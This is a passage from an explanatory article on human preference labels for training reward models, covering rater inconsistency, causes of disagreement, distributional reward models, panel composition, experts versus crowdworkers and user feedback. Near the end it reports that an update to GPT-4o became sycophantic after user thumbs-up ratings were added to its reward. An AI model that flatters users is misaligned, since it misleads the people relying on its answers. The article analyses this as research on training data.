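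The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. A rater who scores mild and severe requests on the same topic very differently will have a high ratio, even if they would repeat every score exactly. The researchers' own unequal pairs are requests on one topic that deserve different scores. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

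### Other explanations

Inattention may explain many of the swings, especially the high score for a reply that only repeated the user's words. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures. The gambling experiments are better evidence that careful people can also be inconsistent. The remedy depends on the cause, because closer supervision might help a distracted rater but cannot give a preference to a rater who has none.

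One possible solution is to add a separate reliability estimate for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model. If someone chooses A three times in four, such a model can represent this as a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. They object that the model would also treat a missing preference, or one that depends on wording, as noise. A statistical model can put guessers in a separate category, as Converse's did, but fitting his model required three answers from each person to the same question, and most preference datasets contain only one.

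Large datasets may also average out some of the damage. With enough labels, random guesses and accidental slips narrow the gap between two scores but do not reverse it. Averaging does not help when the wording or position of an answer pushes many raters in the same direction.

### Inexpensive checks

A developer needs to repeat only a small share of ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who always guesses. A rater who chose at random between two answers would match their earlier answers on 16 or more of 20 repeats less than 1% of the time. But 20 repeats are too few to rank ordinary raters. Someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run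 could easily match on as few as 13 repeats or as many as 19.

Swapping the order of the two answers on some of the repeats requires no extra ratings. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer will look consistent on exact repeats but will contradict the earlier choice after every swap. Raters may not know they have this habit. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

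A developer can test the effect of wording without additional labels by showing different versions of an item to different raters. Somebody has to write the versions, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 1,000 pairs would take two to four hours. That is less than 15 seconds per pair, which seems optimistic when even a small change can alter the question. For example, "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a second criterion to "Is this response accurate?"

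Developers can also let raters say that they have no preference or cannot judge. Ghafouri and colleagues advise against penalising raters who use these options, and suggest tracking how often the options are used, since frequent use on one item may mean that the item or the criterion is unclear. The interface should keep "equally good" separate from "cannot judge". An "equally good" response is a reason to score the two answers alike, but "cannot judge" gives no information about either answer, so the developer should not record it as a tie.

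## Is disagreement between raters an error or a real difference?

One request in the MultiPref dataset asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses style, personal preference and other factors in 356 words, and the other takes 53. If one rater prefers the long answer and another the short one, there are at least four possible explanations:

- *A mistake.* One rater clicked the wrong button, misread the instructions or missed a false statement.
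- *An ambiguous request.* The user may want a quick verdict or a buying guide, and the raters guessed differently.
- *A difference of taste.* Both raters understood the request in the same way, but one likes detail and the other doesn't.
- *A difference of values.* The raters disagree about what an AI should do. Length alone seldom raises this question, but it would come up if the long answer urged the user to avoid newly mined gold and one rater thought a chatbot should not moralise.

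One of the raters may also have had no preference, in which case the disagreement means nothing.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) recommend addressing mistakes with better training and quality control, ambiguity with clearer rules, and differences in values with deliberation about how to accommodate them. They warn that ambiguity and differences in values can be hard to separate. For example, a rule that an AI should encourage freedom and equality is vague, but making it precise means deciding whose idea of freedom to follow.

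### How often raters disagree

The best evidence on ordinary preference data comes from Zhang and colleagues' analysis of individual raters' labels in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters from a pool of 189, who marked every preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, rated by roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States. These workers scored each answer separately, so Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

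A pair counts as "diverging" if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging.

Mistakes alone could produce figures this high. If every pair had a right answer and each of four raters independently missed it 12% of the time, the raters would split on 40% of pairs. But five in six of those splits would have a single dissenter, and strong preferences on both sides should be uncommon. They were fairly common in MultiPref. In 74 of the 500 pairs that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing, some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

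*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found separate clusters of opinion, rather than small variations around an average, in 28% of HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings and 37% of MultiPref's overall preferences. With so few raters per item, however, one careless score could create a second cluster. The paper also found that MultiPref's raters agreed completely about harmlessness on 87% of pairs. This suggests that the raters were not simply inattentive, although it is easy to agree about harm when neither answer is harmful.

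### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories consistently. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

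| Cause | Example from the data | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Told to pretend to be a database server, one AI describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | The two necklace answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two styles of hot pot, as a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
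| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained at two technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one AI says there are none and the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One AI attempts a garbled sum and the other says it can't be evaluated | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
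| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | A number theory question answered with two doubtful algorithms | 14% | 24% |

The four style categories (length, format, taste and complexity) and underspecified tasks account for 63% of the recorded causes of disagreement in MultiPref and 80% in HelpSteer2. Questions of value, which appear mainly in the safety and refusal categories, account for at most a quarter of the causes in MultiPref and almost none in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes some prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains much of the difference. The share of disagreements about values in a developer's own data will therefore depend on which prompts it gives to raters.

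The boundaries between the categories are also less clear than the table suggests. A preference for a simpler account of Schrödinger's cat may come from taste or from a guess about how much physics the user knows. More context would resolve a disagreement about the user's knowledge but not one about taste.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their method cannot fully support this, because the raters gave no reasons for their choices and the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers. None of their categories of disagreement covers a rater who clicked the wrong button or had no preference. The "errors" category is for flaws in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently. If a distracted rater chose the shorter answer in the necklace example at random, the researchers would probably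 have recorded a disagreement about length.

The paper also doesn't report how often the answers differed in length or format when raters agreed. If those differences were just as common in agreed pairs, they would explain little of the disagreement. But the taxonomy does show that careful people can usually disagree reasonably about contested pairs, so it is risky to treat every minority label as a mistake.

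### Reward models that take sides

Standard reward models are about as confident on pairs of answers that raters disagree about as on pairs they agree about. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset and tested them on new pairs. The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when no rater opposed the majority's choice. The average was 80% on contested pairs and 82% when raters had strong preferences on both sides. The HelpSteer2 model was only slightly less confident on contested pairs (72%) than on agreed ones (75%).

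Training the MultiPref model on every rater's label instead of the majority label lowered its average confidence to 67% for pairs the raters agreed on and 66% for contested ones. Its scores therefore still did not distinguish the two. A language model trained against these scores would be rewarded about as much for siding with one group of raters as for giving an answer they all preferred.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out a further limitation of Bradley–Terry models. Because these models give each answer a single score, they can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two scores. But a small gap also represents two answers that everyone considers equally good. A developer might safely choose either answer when everyone considers them equal, but when raters disagree, either choice would disappoint some users.

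### Learning a mean and a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. The version that Zhang and colleagues built uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, and learns it as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The mean estimates how good raters think the answer is on average, and σ estimates how far their opinions spread.
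2. For answers A and B, the difference between the scores also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μA − μB, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB. The correlation ρ allows for raters giving similar answers similar scores, and is based on the share of raters who called the pair a tie.
3. Fixed cut-offs turn the curve into predicted labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant one. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of raters who will give that label.
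4. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares are as close as possible to the actual ones.

Suppose two answers have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split equally between the answers. A Bradley–Terry model with equal scores would predict a 50% chance of each answer being preferred in both cases.

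To identify contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues compared the gap between the means with the size of the spreads. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model had an AUROC of 0.458 and the bell-curve model 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. Both gains over the standard models were about 0.16. The bell-curve model also predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard model did. But with an AUROC of 0.615, it still ranks 38 or 39 of every 100 such comparisons the wrong way round.

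The model can still help find requests that a person should check. Zhang and colleagues applied the HelpSteer2 model to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some AI systems complied and others refused, and another 8 were underspecified. The researchers did not read 50 random prompts for comparison, so it is unclear how much better the model was than picking prompts at random.

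### What a spread can and cannot represent

Strength of preference matters greatly to these models. An older method that used only the direction of each choice scored 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy at predicting choices fell to 53%. Fang and colleagues prove that choices alone cannot determine the size of a spread, because multiplying every answer's mean and standard deviation by ten leaves every predicted choice the same. The fixed cut-offs in Zhang and colleagues' method help, because multiplying the scores by ten would then turn most predicted ties into significant preferences.

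Fang and colleagues' solution adds two yes-or-no labels for whether each answer passes a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are set at scores of 0 and 2. If 84% of raters say an answer passes the low standard and 16% say it passes the high one, its scores must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

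With MultiPref data, this method raised a small reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 72% to between 78% and 82%. But the extra labels came from stronger AI models, not people, so some of the improvement may come from copying those models' judgments. Labels based on a single AI score also cannot reveal disagreement between people. On a second test, based on human preferences, the new models trained on MultiPref did no better than the ordinary one.

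A bell curve also has only one peak. If half the raters give an answer 1 and the other half give it 5, the curve will be centred on 3, a score that nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues' model avoids this by generating 32 possible scores for each answer, and these scores can form several groups. It produced separate groups for 63% of the answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings. But it also did so for 38% of the answers on which raters differed by no more than one point, so separate groups are weak evidence of real disagreement.

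Developers could use a predicted spread to set contested pairs aside or to make a model ask for clarification. They could also subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean, so that training favours answers with less disagreement. Wang and colleagues tried this when choosing the best of several answers, and it improved results by less than 0.4 percentage points. With this penalty, an answer that some people love and others dislike may lose to one that everybody finds passable. The spread does not show whether mistakes, ambiguity, tastes or values caused the disagreement, so developers still have to find out before deciding what to do.

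### When raters accept more than one answer

Sometimes asking raters to choose between answers creates the disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to questions about local culture, language and government. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers, and three people independently marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. Raters could accept all three answers or none.

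On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three raters. Chua and colleagues call the additional answers "hidden consensus" because a system that keeps only the winning answer would discard them. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

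The 79% is much less informative than it looks. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. Suppose each rater had accepted every answer with a probability of 65%, regardless of what it said or what the other raters thought. The probability that at least two of three raters would accept a given answer would be 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or about 72%. At least two of the three answers would then be expected to win such a majority on about 80% of prompts, or 86 prompts, which is one more than the study found.

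Other results fit independent judgments. If raters had agreed perfectly about which answers were acceptable, 65% of answers would have won a majority. In fact, 72% did, exactly the share expected if the raters judged independently. All three raters accepted the same two or three answers on 23 prompts, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The raters may have had good reasons for each judgment, and some of their written explanations are thoughtful, but the counts provide little evidence of a consensus.

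The study makes a better case against relying on forced choice. Raters judged sets of three answers 321 times, and in 225 of those cases (70%) they accepted more than one answer. An interface that required a single winner would have recorded at least one acceptable answer as a loser in each of those 225 cases. Two raters who both accepted answers A and B might also have chosen different winners, which would have appeared in the data as disagreement. On 44 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, so choosing one winner would have required an arbitrary rule.

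However, someone can find two answers acceptable and still clearly prefer one, and a developer may reasonably want to know which. Chua and colleagues did not ask a second group to make forced choices, so they cannot show how often raters would have disagreed. The AI models also tended to hedge on sensitive subjects, which made some answers more alike than the researchers intended, so raters who accepted both were not necessarily accepting two points of view. Developers could learn more by asking raters both which answers are acceptable and which is best.

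### Finding the cause

Written reasons can help separate mistakes from real differences, especially if raters return to them later. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this on a language task known for disagreement between raters. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

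In one item, the first sentence said that the price of a newspaper insert might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that inserts could cost as much as $5. One person had labeled this a contradiction but rejected the label on review, apparently because a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum. Two colleagues still accepted the label.

Raters upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, but 37.6% of the items had at least one label that none of the raters who chose it still defended. Removing these labels reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained after people had corrected their own mistakes. The researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and the proportions for AI answers could be very different. Wu's experiment with swapped answers also showed that people can justify choices they never made,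 so they may defend a label because the reason sounds good.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, which is a cheaper way to catch careless mistakes and cases where a rater has no preference. But if two raters each answer consistently and still disagree, repeated items cannot show whether the cause is taste, values or a misunderstanding of the task.

A developer can test for ambiguity by clarifying the request and checking whether raters still disagree. If they do after learning that the necklace buyer wants a one-line recommendation, taste becomes a more likely explanation. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) added follow-up questions and answers to vague requests, specifying what the user wanted. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some cases they favored a different AI model. The modest increase suggests that ambiguity explains only part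 of the disagreement, though the added context may not always have addressed the point that divided people.

AI models might help to find ambiguous items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models classifying texts disagreed most with people, and with one another, on the texts that people also disagreed about. Checking where models disagree could save money by directing human effort to the items most likely to need clearer instructions. It would miss any ambiguity that the models all resolve in the same way.

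Other patterns become visible only when a dataset records who gave each label. Oesterling and colleagues used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. For each person, they fitted simple rules that predicted which conversations that person would call unsafe, then compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some people marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better instructions could fix this misunderstanding. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was enough.

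The rules only approximate how people decide, and the researchers tested them mainly on AI raters. But the rules can reveal a consistent pattern without anyone having to write explanations. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models of disagreement, describes methods that learn how each rater tends to judge. These methods also need labels linked to individuals, but a random code for each rater is enough, so developers don't have to store names. Many public datasets lack such codes. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier preference datasets either had one rater per pair or published only a combined label.

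## Why does it matter who the raters are?

Linking labels to individual raters shows a developer who disagrees with whom, but only among the people it hired. Developers have two reasons to hire people who differ from one another. The first is accuracy, because people with similar backgrounds tend to make similar mistakes, and hiring more of them doesn't correct those mistakes. The second is representation. When a question depends on values, there may be no mistake to correct, and the choice of raters determines whose view the model learns.

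These reasons lead to different panels. For accuracy, a developer needs raters who make different mistakes, whatever their share of the population. For representation, that share matters, because a group with too few raters will lose votes that it would win among users.

### How shared mistakes shrink a panel

Suppose n raters score an answer and the developer averages their scores. If each rater's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m raters with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

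m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about 9 independent ones (m = 100/10.9). Increasing the number to 1,000 raises m only to 9.9, and m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. The limit is this low even though the correlation is weak enough that one rater's error would explain only 1% of the variance in another's.

Changing the mix of raters can help far more than adding more raters. Suppose 100 raters come from ten backgrounds, ten from each, and their errors correlate at 0.1 within a background but only 0.02 between backgrounds. The panel is as informative as 27 independent raters. If errors were uncorrelated between backgrounds, it would be as informative as 53.

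In practice a developer rarely knows ρ, because measuring errors requires the right answers, and agreement rates don't reveal shared mistakes. Nor can a mixed panel remove a mistake that people of every background make. If everyone likes flattery, recruiting in more countries will produce a more international preference for flattery. (AI judges trained on much the same text may share even more of their errors.)

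### When the sample decides the answer

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If 60% of users prefer the religious reply but only 30% of raters do, the majority label will favour the secular one.

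Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to study such effects. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded each person's background and stated values before collecting 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. The UK and US samples match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM as a whole still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and all participants speak English.

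Model rankings depended on who the raters were. Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement may be chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Raters' backgrounds also affected what they asked about. Americans, for instance, raised abortion more often than people from any other region. When raters write their own prompts, the choice of raters therefore affects both the questions in the dataset and the ratings.

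Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. Some panels had 10 to 100 people drawn from a census-matched sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 and over. Each panel picked the model its members rated highest on average, and the researchers looked at how well that model suited the population.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the United States, all-male panels served the population worse than mixed panels of the same size. All-White panels seemed to serve the population as a whole better than mixed panels, but they served people who were not White worse. A developer that checked only the average would have preferred the all-White panel. No choice would have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite when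 shown with three random others.

Raters' backgrounds do not always matter this much. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose the better of two actions in a series of scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Raters chose actions that showed a given trait at similar rates across all the demographic groups recorded.

### Ratings from different groups

Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings of different groups. Each of their 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated five AI answers for toxicity, stereotypical gender bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy, so participants saw a wide range of answers, some of them vile.

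The researchers estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. They say men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but this is a difference in odds. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would.

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Difference in odds | If 50% of the comparison group agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% would |
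| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% would |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% would |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% would |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% would |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% would |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% would |

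These seven were the only statistically significant differences among 70 comparisons. Chance alone would produce three or four, but four of the seven are too strong to dismiss as chance. The difference between liberals and conservatives on emotional awareness is the weakest. Raters in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings.

### Models trained on one group's feedback

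Ali and colleagues trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters using DPO. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison, so the amount of data could not explain the results.

Models trained on liberals' feedback gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' feedback. Models trained on White participants' feedback did so 4.6 points more often than models trained on Black participants' feedback. Training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conservative and Black participants had rated answers more generously for emotional awareness, so their feedback presumably changed the models less.

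An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the trained models' answers. A model that scored higher for emotional awareness was therefore closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard for it, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the judge 85% of the time, but the researchers don't report whether Black or conservative participants would have agreed with it. The experiment is good evidence that changing the raters changes the model, but it doesn't show which group's feedback is better.

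The rating scale mattered about as much as the raters' gender. Training on five-point toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the five-point answers and, for the yes-or-no version, dropping the neutral ones. The result therefore shows the effect of discarding detail after collecting it. People who saw only two options from the start might have answered differently.

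### Five ways of handling disagreement

How disagreement between raters was handled had larger effects than the make-up of the group. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the same toxicity ratings. In the table below, the number of labels for full consensus is estimated from the share of answers on which all raters agreed, about 15%.

| Method | Labels left | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
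| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full consensus | About 240 to 270 | 0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between training on women's and on men's feedback. The gap between the best and worst methods is nearly six times as large. (The training algorithm mattered too. On combined ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO lowered it by only 0.020.)

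The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that filtering for consensus destroys it. But the consensus models had only about a twentieth as many labels, and the researchers don't report equalising the dataset sizes, although they did so when comparing groups. A model trained on 250 random ratings might have done just as badly, so dataset size could easily explain most of the weak result for full consensus. A fair test would cut all five versions to the same number of examples.

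Size explains the other differences less well. Averaging left one label per answer, just as majority voting did, yet it worked almost as well as keeping three times as many labels. Majority voting did little better than keeping a single rating, perhaps because many of its labels were just one rater's opinion. Each answer had about three raters, who could easily choose three different points on a five-point scale, and the researchers broke ties at random. With ten raters per answer, or a choice between two options, majority voting might have done much better.

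Reducing toxicity is also only one goal, and these results don't show whether the models trained on every rating reflected minority views any better.

### Preferences that raters cannot express

Even a perfectly representative panel can choose only among the answers it sees. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared what people want from chatbots with what chatbots offer. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each one. The researchers had prepared three of the four answers. Two leaned in opposite directions on a question of values, and the third was balanced.

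Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model scores for both secular values and self-expression.

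The spread among people is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each person's position was an average over about seven choices per dimension, if the prompts were divided evenly, so even people with identical tastes would have differed a little by chance. Each model's position was an average over all the prompts, so chance affected it less. But chance cannot explain why the models clustered on one side while people centred on the balanced answers.

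This clustering limits what raters can teach a model. Developers usually produce the answers for a comparison by sampling a model several times. When the researchers drew four answers this way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. A religious rater who sees four secular answers will still choose one, and the dataset will record a preference for a secular answer.

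Instructing one model to write four answers together and "represent diverse values" raised the figure from 15% to 60%. The researchers then trained models to favour particular values, using PRISM's prompts and different sets of answers. Models trained on ordinarily sampled answers barely changed, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge replaced the human raters in this experiment and also scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model could learn from consistent raters, while human raters would be noisier.

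The team used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Anthropic's widely used dataset from 2022 came from 115 raters, all working in English, with one rater per prompt. PRISM also has one rater per prompt, so when ratings differ, it is hard to tell whether the raters disagree or asked different questions. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on the same answers differ.

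### Experts and lay raters

For questions with a right answer, raters' knowledge can matter more than the number of raters. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared crowdworkers' ratings of summaries with experts' ratings. Krippendorff's alpha between the experts and the median crowdworker was 0.02 for coherence and 0.06 for relevance, which is about chance agreement, and well below zero for consistency and fluency. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied. Apparently the crowdworkers rated their general impression of a summary on all four criteria. If so, adding more crowdworkers would not help, because their coherence and fluency scores contain almost no information about those qualities.

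Empathy is a harder case. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at conversations containing a reply that the median expert called dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers lacked nuance or paid too little attention to context.

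The comparison favors experts less than it seems to. The researchers selected the conversations because experts had found a reply dismissive, which leaves little room for experts to disagree. The chance that "at least one" crowdworker dissents also rises with the number of crowdworkers. Experts who learned the same framework may share its blind spots, so by the formula above, three of them may provide little more information than one. And if the question is how a reply feels to the person who receives it, ordinary people also have some authority.

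Expertise does not settle questions of value either. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about how an AI should state its limits were all qualified. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts, like disagreement among lay raters, is more than a data-cleaning problem. A developer might reasonably ask doctors whether a dose is safe, but ask a much broader group how bluntly a chatbot should discuss the risks.

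### Users and paid raters

Users know things that hired raters have to guess. Someone who pastes in a cover letter knows what the job is, and may notice that the AI has praised experience the employer never asked for. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 cases in which a user had criticised or corrected an AI's answer, and asked models to revise the answer with and without seeing that feedback. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model, and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

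An AI judge counted a problem as fixed if the revision addressed the complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. The judge also agreed poorly with human checkers on these real conversations (kappa 0.24). A second experiment is more reliable because the researchers planted known errors in good answers, and the judge's kappa was 0.81. Accurate feedback raised the small model's success rate from 43% to 78%. But an AI that knew where the errors were wrote that feedback, so the experiment doesn't measure how often users' complaints are accurate.

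Many complaints are also personal. An AI filter classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should affect the answers other users get. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. This is useful feedback for that user's next answer, but a model that learned from it in the ordinary way might start making everyone's pasta recipes vegan.

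Quick approval can also reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained of flattery. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers had found the model slightly "off". OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users.

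Both the approval and the complaints came from users. They may have liked individual replies but later grown tired of the pattern or worried about it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Thumbs ratings also come only from users who choose to give them, and developers seldom know how those users differ from the rest. Paid raters are easier to select and instruct, but they don't bear the consequences of the answers they rate.

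### What demographic quotas miss

Developers often try to make a panel representative by setting quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but small groups still have few raters. A group that makes up 5% of the population has 15 members in a representative sample of 300, and a percentage based on 15 people has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Ali and colleagues had 18 participants who used they/them pronouns and 46 over the age of 60. Dividing their sample by the categories they used for age, gender, politics and ethnicity would give 270 combinations, with an average of four people in each.

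Counting small groups only as part of a larger average can hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer a certain answer. A model that swapped the two figures would match the overall preference of 50% exactly but misrepresent both groups. Audits that compare reward models with opinion polls have the same problem if they report only averages.

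Even a large group has no single view. Ali and colleagues found low agreement within the groups they studied, so one conservative's opinion is a poor guide to another's. The part of a person's background that matters can also change with the question. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, and to say which parts of their identity had influenced them. One Black woman cited her gender for the job advertisement and her ethnicity for the skincare one.

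Two women reacted in opposite ways to the skincare advertisement's promise of "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One, who was unhappy with her skin, said it made her feel good, and the other took it to mean she wasn't pretty enough. Some participants named people they could not speak for. The woman who had cited her gender and ethnicity said she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people.

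A developer can learn more from these explanations than from a box marked "female", but they are slow to collect. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on the task, including the preparatory exercises, and judged only two texts. Some found it upsetting to revisit painful memories. Because the task asked for a connection with their identity, it may also have led people to find one where there was none. Arzberger and colleagues did not test whether such explanations improve a model.

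Quotas also don't change how raters are recruited. A sample from a crowdwork website can match the census on age and still consist entirely of people who do paid tasks online, and a 75-year-old who does so may be unlike most people of that age. Wu and Bodhwani think demographic labels are best justified for defining a population and checking who is missing from it, rather than for inferring what a group believes. They also advise testing models on questions where groups mostly agree. A model that predicts a sharp difference between men and women on such a question has learned a stereotype, even if every quota was filled.

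## How are unreliable raters found, and how is one label inferred from many?

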